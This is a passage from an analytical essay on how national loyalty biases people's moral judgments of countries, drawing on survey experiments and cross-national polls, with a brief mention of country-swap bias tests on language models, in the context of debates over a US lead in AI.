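*We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* (Xu, Chewning and Wang, 2025) found that alliances produced no double standard in two preregistered survey experiments, with 1,000 and 4,002 American adults. Respondents read that a country was within six months of having a nuclear bomb, and said whether the United States should attack its nuclear sites. The researchers varied whether the country imprisoned or tortured citizens for their beliefs, and whether it was an American ally.

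In the larger survey, 47.9% favored an attack when the country violated human rights and 37.3% when it did not. Support for attacking a violator was almost the same whether or not it was an ally, at 46.9% for non-allies and half a point lower for allies. A survey of this size could miss a gap of a few points, but it would probably have detected a large one.

The result is narrow because the experiment compared two foreign countries and asked about war. People may be more willing to excuse an ally when the choice is milder than bombing it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which citizens were less willing to impose sanctions or cut aid when the abuser was a strategic partner. So a citizen of an allied country may hold the United States to the same standard as other states on some questions and excuse it on others.

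Recent studies have also varied who the victim of an attack is. *More Equal than Others*, a preprint, reports that American respondents generally sided with the invaded country, but that this support weakened and sometimes vanished when the victims were of a different race or religion. The French study in *We're All the Same* found that people high in national narcissism similarly gave less weight to Ukrainian victims. Someone who gives less weight to some victims will do so whichever country harms them, so this favors her own country over a rival only if her country's victims are mostly people she feels little for.

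### When a different rating is reasonable

None of these gaps is necessarily a mistake. Suppose that two countries, A and B, each move missiles toward a neighbor's border, and that a country planning an attack is twice as likely to do this as one that only wants to defend itself. Before the news, a reader sees a 10% chance that A is planning an attack and a 50% chance that B is. The news should raise her estimates to about 18% for A and 67% for B. She then judges the same act very differently without having made an error in reasoning.

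Whether her double standard is correct then depends on where she got the 10% and the 50%. It is correct if they reflect the two countries' records. If she absorbed them from a press that reports B's offenses but not A's, her reasoning is sound but her figures are wrong, and her view of A is still too kind. An experiment that changes only the country's name can't distinguish these cases. The impartialist can't answer her critic by citing her background beliefs, because the critic doubts that those beliefs are fair.

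She can also make a mistake even if her starting figures are right. She may read B's missiles as a threat because she believes B is aggressive, and then count that threat as new evidence that B is aggressive. The evidence supports a move from 50% to 67%. If she treats the attack plan as established, she moves further than that because she has counted B's reputation twice. After a few dozen ambiguous events, her opinion of B will be much worse than the events justify.

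Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, worked out the general problem. Researchers change one detail of a story in order to see its effect, but readers use that detail to guess at others. When a story calls a country a democracy, for instance, readers become more likely to place it in Europe. Let *Z* be the country's name, *B* the reader's background beliefs and *Y* her rating of the act. The name can affect *Y* directly, which would be loyalty, or it can affect *Y* by changing *B*. The experiment isolates the direct effect only if the versions are information equivalent, meaning that

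*B*(*Z* = own country) = *B*(*Z* = other country).

When an experiment uses real countries, changing the country almost always changes what participants assume about other details of the scenario, because people have different beliefs about the United States and Russia. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers showed any awareness of this problem in only 14% of them. To check for it, they recommend asking participants what they assumed about details that the change should not have affected.

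Tests of AI language models suggest that background beliefs can produce a double standard without any pride. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to judge events between pairs of countries, then swapped the countries. The swap sometimes changed a model's verdict sharply, and the size of the change depended on the model and the pair. A language model presumably has no national self-esteem to protect, so its double standard more likely comes from its developers' choices or from the text it learned from, which is also part of how people learn about foreign countries.

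*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) defines a model's bias toward a nation as the distance between the nation's actual characteristics and the model's picture of it, since some countries do behave more selfishly than others. The definition applies equally well to people, and it means that someone who rates two very different countries the same is also biased.

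### Designs that rule out the reasonable explanation

Dafoe and colleagues tried several ways to keep participants from adding their own assumptions to a scenario. Asking them to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Spelling out more details helped, but only for those details and others closely tied to them. If a story about an air strike gives the pilot's orders and the number of dead, a reader can still make her own assumptions about how carefully the air force chose its target.

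Stories in which chance decides the feature of interest worked best. To test for national bias, such a story might describe two allied air forces that plan a mission together and toss a coin to decide whose pilot flies it. The pilot then kills civilians by mistake. Because of the coin toss, the pilot's nationality gives the reader almost no information about the planners' motives, so a gentler rating for her own country's pilot would be hard to defend. Dafoe and colleagues warn that such designs raise other problems. One obvious problem is that few real foreign policy decisions are left to chance.

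Researchers can also invent the countries. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes six studies by Julia Elad-Strenger and colleagues with Israeli and American participants. In some versions, participants read about a war between made-up countries and imagined themselves as either citizens of the attacking state or neutral observers. Participants have no background knowledge of a made-up country, so if "citizens" accepted more civilian deaths than observers did, only the role could explain it. The finding Petrova reports is about politics instead, with people on the right accepting more civilian deaths than people on the left in both roles. Imagining citizenship is a weak substitute for having it, so this design would probably underestimate people's bias toward their own country.

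Surveys about invented countries can reveal what affects people's judgments besides loyalty. The political scientist Scott Sagan asked Americans about soldiers in a war between two hypothetical countries, and they gave more leeway to soldiers defending their country than to soldiers of the aggressor (Stanford News, 2019). Sagan had thought that Americans were too forgiving only of their own military, because it was theirs. The survey suggests that they forgive whichever side they think is in the right. If so, an American who assumes that American wars are just would excuse American soldiers even without any special loyalty to them, and any bias would be in that assumption.

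Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality* describes research in which people judged most conduct by which side of the war a soldier was on, but condemned abhorrent acts, such as defiling enemy corpses, equally on both sides. The researchers add that a seven-point scale can hide small differences between ratings near its end. If people judge states the same way, citizens would excuse their own government mostly in ambiguous cases, which make up much of foreign policy.

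There is also a way to measure bias without inventing anything, if citizens of both countries rate both countries. Let *d* be the true difference between A and B on some scale of goodwill, positive if A is better. Citizens of A see a gap in A's favor of *d* + *i*, where *i* is their bias. Citizens of B see a gap in B's favor of −*d* + *j*, where *j* is theirs. Adding the two gaps gives

(*d* + *i*) + (−*d* + *j*) = *i* + *j*.

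The true difference cancels out, so the sum measures the total bias whatever the two countries are really like.

The Israeli and Palestinian ratings allow this calculation if each side's motives are scored as love minus hatred. Israelis rated their own side 0.80 and Palestinians −1.04, a gap of 1.84. Palestinians rated their own side 0.05 and Israelis −0.68, a gap of 0.73. Together the two publics favored themselves by 2.57 points more than any facts could justify, when each gap could be at most 6. This holds even though rockets and bombing are different acts, because *d* includes that difference, but it assumes that both groups used the answer scale in the same way.

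The method can't show how much of the combined bias belongs to each public. One public might have all of it, and a citizen of either country could believe that hers is the accurate one. Oskamp's results can't give even the combined bias, because all his raters were American. If researchers asked Americans and Chinese people today to rate his paired acts, attributed to the United States and China, they could calculate the combined bias of the two publics whose governments are competing for the lead in AI.

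## Experiments that hide the country or ask for the other side's view

If a country's name biases how people judge its actions, researchers can try to remove the effect by hiding the name, or by keeping it and asking people to consider the other side's point of view. Hiding the name has worked better so far, but it suits only questions that still make sense without the names.

Experiments that hide the country borrow the "veil of ignorance" from moral philosophy. John Harsanyi proposed the idea, and John Rawls later named it. It means judging an arrangement without knowing which place in it you will occupy. Few people would endorse slavery if they might turn out to be slaves. In an experiment's *veil condition*, people judge without knowing which party is their own country. This is a natural test for impartialists, who claim to judge as though they might have been born anywhere.

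### Dividing the cost of cutting emissions

In *Behind the veil of ignorance*, Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) asked 332 American students at Carnegie Mellon University and 292 Chinese students at Renmin University in Beijing how two parties should fairly divide a large cost. One party was richer but growing slowly, and the other was poorer but growing fast. Students used a slider to set each party's share, from none of the cost to all of it, while graphs showed how each division would change both parties' incomes. After choosing the division they thought fairest, they saw its consequences in figures and could revise their answer.

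Each student read one of three stories, assigned at random. In one, the United States and China had to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In another, "Country A" and "Country B" had to build a dam to prevent floods, and in the third, two farmers had to divert a stream. The incomes, growth rates and costs were the same in all three stories and were based on estimates for the United States and China. The students did not know that other versions existed.

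The table gives the average share of the cost that students assigned to the poorer party, which was China in the first story.

| Story | American students | Chinese students | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, emissions | 41.7% | 26.3% | 15.4 |
| Country A and Country B, dam | 33.9% | 33.6% | 0.3 |
| Two farmers, stream | 37.9% | 34.8% | 3.1 |

The gap with the countries named was far too large to be due to chance, but the other two could have been. So the two groups don't seem to have different ideas of fairness. Kriss and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen American student and a randomly chosen Chinese student would agree without either conceding anything. On a scale where 1 means they agree as often as two students from the same country would, the figure was 0.54 with the countries named and 0.95 in the dam story.

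The dam story also makes it possible to estimate how much of the combined bias came from each group, which ratings of real countries can't do. Compared with students who read that story, Americans who saw the real names favored their own country by 7.8 points more, and Chinese students favored theirs by 7.2 points more. If the disguised answers are a fair baseline, the two groups were about equally biased.

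One can challenge that baseline because the disguise changed more than the names. A student who reads about American and Chinese emissions may remember that the United States has emitted more over its history, or that China emits a great deal today. Both facts bear on who should pay, and the dam story has no counterpart to either. But if students had simply added relevant facts, both groups would probably have moved the same way from the disguised answer. Instead, they moved in opposite directions. Either they picked the facts that suited them or they had heard different ones, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

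A few results hint at motive. The researchers started the slider at a random end, and Chinese students gave China a smaller share of the cost when it started at the end that favored China, but not in the disguised stories. Kriss and colleagues take this as a sign of motive, since one-sided information wouldn't obviously make people more sensitive to where a slider starts. Among the Americans, those who called themselves very patriotic put about 13 points more of the cost on China than the others did, though only about one in seven gave that answer. Democrats put roughly 10 points less on China. Among the Chinese students, being very patriotic made no clear difference.

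Of the Carnegie Mellon students who were not American citizens, 31 read the story that named the countries. On average, they assigned China 33.2% of the cost, which was between the American and Chinese averages and very close to what both groups said in the dam story. The sample is too small to rely on heavily, but the result is what one would expect if hiding the countries had brought out something like an uninvolved person's view.

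### Choosing a rule that favors one's country

People can be biased and still follow a rule that sounds fair, because there is usually more than one such rule to choose from. Kriss and colleagues describe an older experiment by van Avermaet in which people filled out questionnaires and then divided a payment between themselves and another participant. When the other person had worked half as long and done half as much, they divided the money in proportion to the work and kept two thirds. When the other person had worked twice as long and done twice as much, they split it equally. Either division seems fair by itself, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

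Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2010), in *A Fair Share*, found a similar pattern among ordinary citizens. In late 2009 they surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities about how the world should share the cost of a 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Each respondent chose four times between two options, each combining a rule for dividing the cost among countries with a yearly cost to the respondent's household. From these choices the researchers estimated how much a household would pay to have one rule instead of another. The values below, in dollars a year adjusted for prices, show how much people liked each rule relative to the average of the four rules.

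| Countries pay according to | Share for the United States and similar countries | Share for China and similar countries | Value to Americans | Value to Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 67% | 18% | −$9 | +$141 |
| Emissions above an equal amount per person | 55% | 38% | −$22 | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | 29% | +$9 | +$90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% | +$22 | −$154 |

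Chinese respondents ranked the rules exactly in order of cost to China, from cheapest to most expensive. Americans almost did the same for their own country, but they liked the per-person rule least, even though charging for past emissions would have cost the United States more. Household costs were a separate part of each option, so respondents' own bills can't easily explain the pattern. People wanted their country to pay less, or they believed that the rules under which it paid less were fairer.

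University graduates in the United States valued the current-emissions rule, which would cost their country the least, at $34, against $16 for other Americans. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that graduates may have been better at working out the numbers. If so, education helped them see their national interest but did not lead them to discount it. Most people who write impartial arguments for a national AI lead are highly educated, and this result gives them little reason to think their education protects them from national bias.

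The survey had no veil condition, however, so it couldn't detect sincere views that happened to favor the respondent's country. Someone in a country that industrialized late might think that past emissions matter most, whichever country she was asked about. Respondents also named the rules they preferred, which may not be the ones they thought fairest.

Brick and Visser (2015), in *What Is Fair?*, added the missing comparison without disguising the problem. People from the United States, the European Union, China, India and South Africa played a threshold game about climate change for real money, in which they paid into a common fund and benefited only if the total reached a set level. In one version, players represented their own country and chose a principle for sharing the cost. In the other, they chose the principle before learning which country they had been randomly assigned.

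This design meets the main objection to the dam story, because players in both versions knew that the subject was climate change. Comparing the two, Brick and Visser concluded that American and Chinese players had used two of the principles, charging countries for past pollution and charging them for future pollution, in line with their own material interest. But the game paid players according to the country they represented, so an American player could have been looking after her own winnings and not her nation. The experiment is better evidence that people bend principles toward their interests than that they do so out of national feeling.

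### Asking people to see the other side

In real disputes, people know which countries are involved, so the names can't be hidden. A common remedy for bias is *perspective taking*, which means trying to work out how a situation looks to someone else, with or without sympathy for them. The hope is that an American who considers how American power looks from Beijing will judge both countries more fairly.

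Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran experiments on members of the American and Chinese publics. A security dilemma arises when one state arms to defend itself and another takes this for preparation to attack. According to Abbe (2026), in the US Army War College Press monograph *Perceiving a Competitor*, the experiments date from 2016 and used two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. Respondents from both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively. The Chinese respondents thought far worse of American intentions than the Americans did of Chinese ones.

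Considering the other side's view first made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in reply. According to Abbe, the exercise strengthened Chinese respondents' existing tendency to see American actions as signs of resolve rather than trust. This makes sense if people base their idea of the other side's view on what they already believe about it, so that someone who thinks Washington wants dominance will assume its actions serve that aim when considering its view.

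The difference may have more to do with distrust than with nationality. Abbe points out that American opinion of China soured after 2016, and that the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. Abbe suggests that Americans might now react much as the Chinese respondents did, but nobody can know without repeating the experiment. The hardening effect is also open to dispute. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyzes survey and experimental data from both countries, finds that perspective taking reduced the wish to escalate, while nationalism was consistently associated with more hawkish views.

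Explaining the problem to people has not done much better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted some respondents to consider how each side's fear feeds the other's, and others to consider trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, or the difference between offensive and defensive arms. None of the prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat.

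Abbe reviews smaller experiments that help to show when taking the other side's perspective works. Students in Zhejiang, China, sent more money to a partner after taking the partner's perspective in a cooperative game, and less in a competitive one. In a simulated arms race among Canadians, pairs in which both players took the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes, but individual players who did so tended to win more for themselves. Understanding a rival is useful for beating it as well as for making peace with it, and an AI race is clearly a competitive setting.

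In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons, after telling some of them to consider the view of China's or India's leader. On average, this barely increased support. The effect was much larger among independents and moderate Republicans, who held less fixed views than strong partisans and started out less favorable to such treaties than Democrats. Considering the leader's view worked mostly by making people feel warmer toward other countries, which doesn't mean they understood those countries better.

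People who try to take another's perspective may also get it wrong. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, asked 839 Americans about climate change or illegal immigration. Half rated how far nine kinds of harm, such as injury or financial loss, explained their own worries about one of the issues. The others guessed how people worried about that issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people plausibly give, and compared the results with randomly generated answers.

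The guessers beat chance overall, but only because of those who also thought the issue dangerous. The others were accurate less often than chance. Their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, so they were trying but had a mistaken picture of what worried people think. Sharing a party or an ideology with the worried group did not explain the difference, and thinking about the group's emotions first did not significantly improve accuracy.

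The experiment was about climate change and immigration, not foreign powers, and its participants were not enemies. But the result suggests that an American who doesn't think American power is dangerous may struggle to imagine why an Iranian or a Chinese citizen fears it. Even if she tries hard, she may come up with reasons that aren't theirs and find those reasons weak. Abbe advises finding out what the other side thinks and testing one's assumptions against evidence instead of relying on imagination.

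### Could a choice about AI be disguised?

The experiments with hidden countries show that knowing which side is one's own can greatly change a judgment of fairness. Neither the Kriss experiment nor the Brick and Visser game shows that the judgment people make without knowing is correct, because the disguised question may leave out something that matters. If a fair division of climate costs should depend on past emissions, then American and Chinese students agreed on about 34% in the dam story because the story left out something important. The 26% that Chinese students gave when the countries were named could then be closer to the truth, even if they reached it partly for a bad reason.

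That condition is very hard to meet for the comparison at the center of the impartialist case. Whether the United States or China would use a commanding AI lead better depends on their courts, their wars, how they treat minorities and how they choose their leaders. Participants would recognize both countries from these details within a couple of sentences, but would have nothing to judge without them. Kriss and colleagues avoided this problem because their question needed only incomes and growth rates. They did not propose the veil as a procedure for actual climate negotiations.

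Researchers could still hide the country's name for parts of the AI question. They could retell the US government's order to Anthropic as a story about a "Country A" that cuts off every foreign user of its best AI systems overnight. They could ask some Americans and Chinese people whether this was acceptable, and ask others the same question with the country named as the United States or as China. A citizen could do something similar alone by writing down what a good leader in AI would owe to foreigners before asking which state comes closest. That would keep her from choosing a standard to fit her country. She would still have to predict whether her own government would meet that standard, and she couldn't hide the country's name from herself when doing so.

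## Surveys that put one question to citizens and to foreigners

A survey question about whether the United States or China would make better use of a lead in AI has to name them both, but researchers can put it to people from different countries. The *insider-outsider gap* is the difference between how a state's citizens and foreigners rate it on the same question.

### Americans and 36 other publics

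In 2026, 46% of Americans said that the United States considers other countries' interests when it makes foreign policy, compared with a median of 32% across 36 other countries. These figures come from *Comparing how Americans and others around the world view the United States* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 3,507 American adults in March and 42,151 adults elsewhere between February and May. The 36 countries include many American allies, but not China or Russia.

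The table gives the share of people who agreed with each statement. The party columns include people who only lean toward a party.

| Statement about the United States | Americans | Republicans | Democrats | Foreign median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It considers other countries' interests | 46% | 70% | 24% | 32% |
| It contributes to peace and stability | 57% | 82% | 35% | 35% |
| Its government respects its people's freedoms | 57% | 79% | 38% | 39% |
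| It interferes in other countries' affairs | 83% | 77% | 89% | 75% (17 countries) |

The statement about other countries' interests comes closest to measuring benevolence. Americans were 14 points above the foreign median on that statement and 22 points above it on peace.

Nearly all of the gap comes from Republicans. Democrats rated their country 8 points below the foreign median on considering others' interests, and within a point of it on peace and freedoms. The Republican figure for peace is higher than in any of the 36 countries, including the Philippines (77%). If Americans overrated their country only because it was theirs, we would expect both parties to overrate it.

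This doesn't make Democrats neutral judges. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, 72% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that the United States contributed to peace, as Wike, Schulman and colleagues (2026) report in *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other Countries*. That share had fallen by about half among Democrats by 2026, under Donald Trump, and risen by 12 points among Republicans. American foreign policy changed in those three years, but it can't have become both much better and much worse for peace. At least one party's supporters changed their minds for some reason besides the facts, and party loyalty is the obvious candidate.

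Wike and colleagues also found that 84% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans think the United States should take other countries' interests into account even if that means compromising. So at present Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want their country to give weight to foreigners, and less likely to believe that it does. An American impartialist wants the same thing, and if she also shares Democrats' politics, we can infer little about her own error from the average American's gap.

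Americans sometimes judge their country less favorably than foreigners do. Pew Research Center's *In middle-income nations, most say the U.S. interferes in other countries’ affairs* (2026) found that 83% of Americans said the U.S. interferes a great deal or a fair amount, a larger share than in any of 17 middle-income countries, where the highest was 81%, in Thailand. This counts somewhat against the explanation that people overrate their country because they haven't heard what it does abroad.

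But people can admit that their country interferes and still approve of it. Since 77% of Republicans said that the United States interferes and 82% said that it contributes to peace, at least 59% must believe both. In Kenya the figures were 77% and 74%, so at least half of Kenyans must believe both too.

### Were they answering the same question?

Pew asked Americans whether the United States takes into account the interests of "other countries around the world", but it asked people elsewhere about the interests of countries like their own. A Swede therefore had to think of countries like Sweden, while an American could think of any country, such as Israel.

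The difference matters because the United States doesn't treat all countries alike. In *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026), the share of people who said the US considers the interests of countries like theirs ran from 8% in Sweden to 74% in the Philippines. An American who says her government considers other countries' interests and a Swede who says it ignores Sweden's could both be right. The question about peace was worded the same everywhere, so the 22-point gap on peace is better evidence that Americans and foreigners really disagree.

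The survey method can also affect the results. Most of the Americans answered online, while people in many other countries spoke to an interviewer and may have answered more politely. In 2021, 63% of Australians who answered online called the United States a reliable partner, against 76% of those who answered by telephone. That 13-point difference is almost as large as the gap between Americans and foreigners on whether the United States considers others' interests. If Americans also give their country higher ratings by telephone, the real gap is wider than the surveys show.

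A median has another drawback for an impartialist. It counts countries, not people, so Sweden's 8% affects it as much as India's 45%. When each country's answer is weighted by its population, roughly 40% of people in the 36 countries said that the United States considers the interests of countries like theirs. Americans are then only about 6 points more favorable than everyone else, not 14. This result depends heavily on India, which supplies more than a third of the weight and where about one person in five gave no answer.

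### American and foreign answers since 2002

Pew has asked the question about other countries' interests since 2002, so its surveys can show whether Americans rate their country highly whatever it does. The table shows the share who said that the United States considers those interests, and who was president at the time. Both the American and the foreign figures come from Wike and colleagues.

| Year | President | Americans | Germans | Britons | French | Kenyans |
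|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | George W. Bush | 75% | 53% | 44% | 21% | 53% |
| 2007 | George W. Bush | 59% | 27% | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| 2009 | Barack Obama | 78% | 54% | 42% | 34% | 74% |
| 2018 | Donald Trump | 57% | 19% | 27% | 18% | 63% |
| 2023 | Joe Biden | 71% | 60% | 49% | 30% | 72% |
| 2026 | Donald Trump | 46% | 23% | 26% | 10% | 68% |

Americans answered by telephone up to 2018 and mostly online after that, so the change of method may explain part of the latest fall.

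American, German, British and French opinion all moved in the same direction from each row to the next, so American opinion responds to something that Europeans can see too. But it starts from a higher level. In these six years the American figure was 11 to 38 points above the German one, under presidents of both parties. A lasting gap like this could mean that Americans give their country extra credit. It could also mean that Europeans begrudge American power, or that Germans demand more of an ally before they say it considers their interests.

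The Kenyan results make it harder to believe that foreigners in general judge grudgingly. In 2007, 2018 and 2026, Kenyans had a higher opinion than Americans did of how the United States treats other countries. In 2026, so did people in the Philippines, Israel, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Ghana.

American opinion also changed mostly in one party. According to Wike and colleagues, at least two thirds of Republicans have said in every survey that the United States considers other countries' interests. The share of Democrats who said it does not was about half toward the end of Bush's presidency, 61% in Trump's first term and 75% in 2026. In 2026, a majority of all Americans (53%) said it does not for the first time. The 2026 interviews took place about three weeks into the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February, when one might have expected Americans to rally behind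 their government.

The gap between American and foreign opinion of US goodwill depends on the question and the year. In both 2023 and 2026, Pew asked people in 22 countries whether the United States contributes to peace and whether it considers other countries' interests. On peace, the median in those countries fell from 61% to 33%, while the American figure fell only from 69% to 57%, so the gap grew from 8 points to 24. On considering others' interests, the gap shrank from about 27 points to 22. A constant American bias could not have produced both changes, so subtracting a fixed number of points is not enough to correct an American's estimate of her country's goodwill.

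### A 2008 poll about the morality of foreign policy

Unlike the Pew questions, an older poll asked people to compare their own country with others. Between July and September 2008, WorldPublicOpinion.org, a project managed at the University of Maryland, asked 21,618 people in 21 nations to rate the morality of their own country's foreign policy as above average, about average or below average.

WorldPublicOpinion.org's *Most People Think Their Nation's Foreign Policy Is Morally No Better Than Average* (2009) reports that across 21 nations, 41% rated their own country's foreign policy "average", 24% "above average" and 21% "below average". "Above average" was the most common answer only in Jordan, India and, narrowly, China, where 38% chose it and 36% chose "average". In Mexico, 54% chose "below average". The project's director, Steven Kull, concluded that people may be "more realistic than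 is often assumed".

Respondents also rated the foreign policy of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A *net score* is the percentage who said "above average" minus the percentage who said "below average". Among Americans, 24% rated US foreign policy above average and 16% below, a net score of +8. Across the other 20 publics, the averages were 20% and 32%, a net score of −12.

| State | Net score from its own public | Net score from the other 20 publics | Gap |
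|---|---|---|---|
| China | +30 | −13 | 43 |
| Russia | +22 | −17 | 39 |
| United States | +8 | −12 | 20 |
| France | +6 | +1 | 5 |
| Britain | −6 | +4 | −10 |

Britons thought worse of their country's foreign policy than foreigners did. The gaps were largest in China and Russia, the two of the five countries with the least press freedom, which fits the idea that one-sided information inflates people's view of their country. But some Chinese and Russian respondents may have been unwilling to criticize their government to a stranger. One can also use the foreigners' answers to check what Chinese people believe about their country's reputation.

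In 13 of the 21 nations, people gave at least one of the five powers a higher net score than they gave their own country, though in France, Egypt and Thailand the margin was only a point or two. Americans were among the 13, giving Britain +15 and their own country +8.

### Bias between rivals and between allies

In 2008 both publics rated both countries, which was not the case in the American studies of the Cold War, so the two publics' biases can be combined. Americans gave China a net score of −53, 61 points below their own country. Chinese respondents gave the United States +2, 28 points below their own. Adding the two gaps, as with the Israeli and Palestinian ratings, gives a combined bias of 89 points. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs. A negative figure means that people rated the other country above their own.

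| Pair | Lead the first public gave its own country | Lead the second public gave its own country | Combined bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans and Russians | 57 | 67 | 124 |
| Americans and Chinese | 61 | 28 | 89 |
| Americans and French | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Chinese and Russians | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Americans and Britons | −7 | 13 | 6 |
| Britons and French | −6 | −2 | −8 |

The combined bias was very large between Americans and either of their main rivals, and close to zero between Americans and Britons. Britons and the French each rated the other country above their own. In 2008, this bias probably did not mislead Americans much when they compared their country with Britain, but they had much more reason to doubt their judgment when they compared it with China. The impartialist case for a national AI lead depends on the comparison with China.

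The comparison assumes, as such comparisons usually do, that both publics used the scale in the same way. A net score also ignores how far above or below average people thought a country was. Chinese respondents were reluctant to rate foreign powers, and a third of them gave no rating of the United States. Their answers might have changed the combined figure considerably, though it would take a large change to bring 89 down to 6.

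The opinion of the other 19 publics is the poll's nearest thing to a neutral standard for dividing the 89 points between Americans and Chinese people. Those publics gave the United States about −13 and China about −11. By that standard, Americans exaggerated their country's advantage by about 62 points and Chinese people theirs by about 27. About two thirds of the American error came from rating China too low, and the rest from rating the United States too high.

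But the 19 publics were not impartial either, and they disagreed sharply. The French and the Germans both gave China −55, slightly lower than the American score, and Britons gave it −48. Kenyans gave it +21 and Egyptians +20. So the American view of China was typical of rich Western democracies. People there may have seen something true about China, or heard the same news and feared the same things. The same uncertainty applies to Eagles and Tobin's French-Canadian students, who shared a weaker form of the American double standard toward the Soviet Union.

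The answers are also 18 years old. They date from the last months of George W. Bush's presidency, five years into the Iraq war and before Xi Jinping came to power in China.

### Trust to regulate AI

In 2025, Pew Research Center also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% did, almost as many as trusted their own country to do so (55%).

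The insider-outsider gap for the United States here is 7 points (44% of Americans against a median of 37%), half the gap on considering others' interests. Americans trusted the European Union about as much as their own government, at 43%. They showed little sign of favoring their own side except on China, which 13% of them trusted, about half the median of 27%.

In most of the countries surveyed, people who supported the governing party trusted their own country to regulate AI more than people who didn't (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States. Trust in one's own country was highest in India, at 89%, and 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust.

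The question is a poor guide to goodwill, because a government could regulate AI effectively for its own citizens and still let its companies sell dangerous systems abroad. A person could also trust China to control its AI companies firmly and still fear how it would use their products. But people may not separate effectiveness from goodwill when they answer. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Few people can have detailed opinions about American AI rules, so many respondents were probably reporting how much they liked the country.

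### How outsiders compare the United States and China

Premise 3 of the impartialist case compares the United States and China, and Pew Research Center has asked people in other countries to rate both. Across 20 countries surveyed every year from 2023 to 2026, the median share with a favorable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while the median for China rose from 32% to 46%.

Of the 36 countries in the 2026 survey, only India, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea, Israel and Poland viewed the United States more favorably than China. In Canada, favorable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while favorable views of China rose from 14% to 44%. A Canadian impartialist who thinks the United States should stay ahead would have agreed with most other Canadians in 2023, but would not now.

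Xi was in power throughout those three years, so a change of government doesn't explain China's rise. Part of the rise may be a contrast effect, in which people think better of one power because the other has disappointed them.

The results are more mixed on questions about specific conduct. The figures below are medians. Pew asked about freedoms in all 36 countries, and used the other four questions to compare the powers in 17 middle-income countries.

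| Statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| It respects its own people's freedoms | 39% | 26% |
| It interferes in other countries' affairs | 75% | 45% |
| It considers the interests of countries like ours | 42% | 57% |
| It contributes to peace and stability | 40% | 58% |
| It is a reliable partner for our country | 49% | 69% |

People in these 17 countries are the outsiders with the least say in the American and Chinese governments, and they rated China better than the United States on all four foreign policy questions. An American advocate of an AI lead would expect the world to think nearly the opposite.

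Weighting the countries by population changes the result again. In 13 of the 17 countries, more people said that China considers their country's interests than said so of the United States, by margins as wide as 79% to 32% in Pakistan. But in India, which has nearly half of the group's people, 45% said so of the United States and 31% of China. Counting every person equally shrinks China's 15-point advantage on this question to about 2 points (roughly 46% to 44%).

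Outsiders also have their own interests in the comparison. India and the Philippines, the two countries that most clearly favored the United States on this question, both have territorial disputes with China. Pakistan is a close partner of China and a rival of India. A Filipino who has watched Chinese ships challenge her country's claims has direct evidence of how China treats a weaker neighbor, but less evidence of how it would treat Kenya. An impartialist can use judgments like hers, but would have to take into account where each one comes from.

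Foreigners can also be wrong. When asked about freedoms, 57% of Americans said their own government respects its people's freedoms, and 13% said China's does. The foreign medians for the two governments were only 13 points apart, and in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand more people said this of China than of the United States. China bans opposition parties and censors the press, and its citizens can't vote their leaders out. Here the American public, despite its bias, was probably nearer the truth than the foreign median. Some people may have used the question to express anger at American foreign policy, which could also affect their answers to other questions.

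A gap between citizens' and foreigners' answers can't by itself show which side is wrong. Laws and court cases can settle a disagreement about freedoms, but it is harder to check whether a government gives weight to foreigners' interests. On that question, a 14-point gap could reflect American self-flattery, foreign resentment or both.

### How quickly ratings change

Opinion of the United States can shift within weeks. American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, just as Pew's interviewers were starting. Pew Research Center's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) compares earlier and later respondents, adjusting for age, gender, education and, where possible, politics. In Greece, India, Italy, Kenya, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Thailand, later respondents viewed the United States significantly less favorably. In Pakistan, which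 hosted the first peace talks between the United States and Iran in April, opinion improved slightly.

A change this fast could be a sensible response to news about how the United States behaves, but in several countries people's view of their own economy worsened at the same time. South Korea depends on energy that passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and its energy prices rose sharply during the interviews. A Korean whose fuel bill has jumped knows what an American decision has cost her, but she knows much less about Washington's goodwill, meaning how much weight it gave to that cost.

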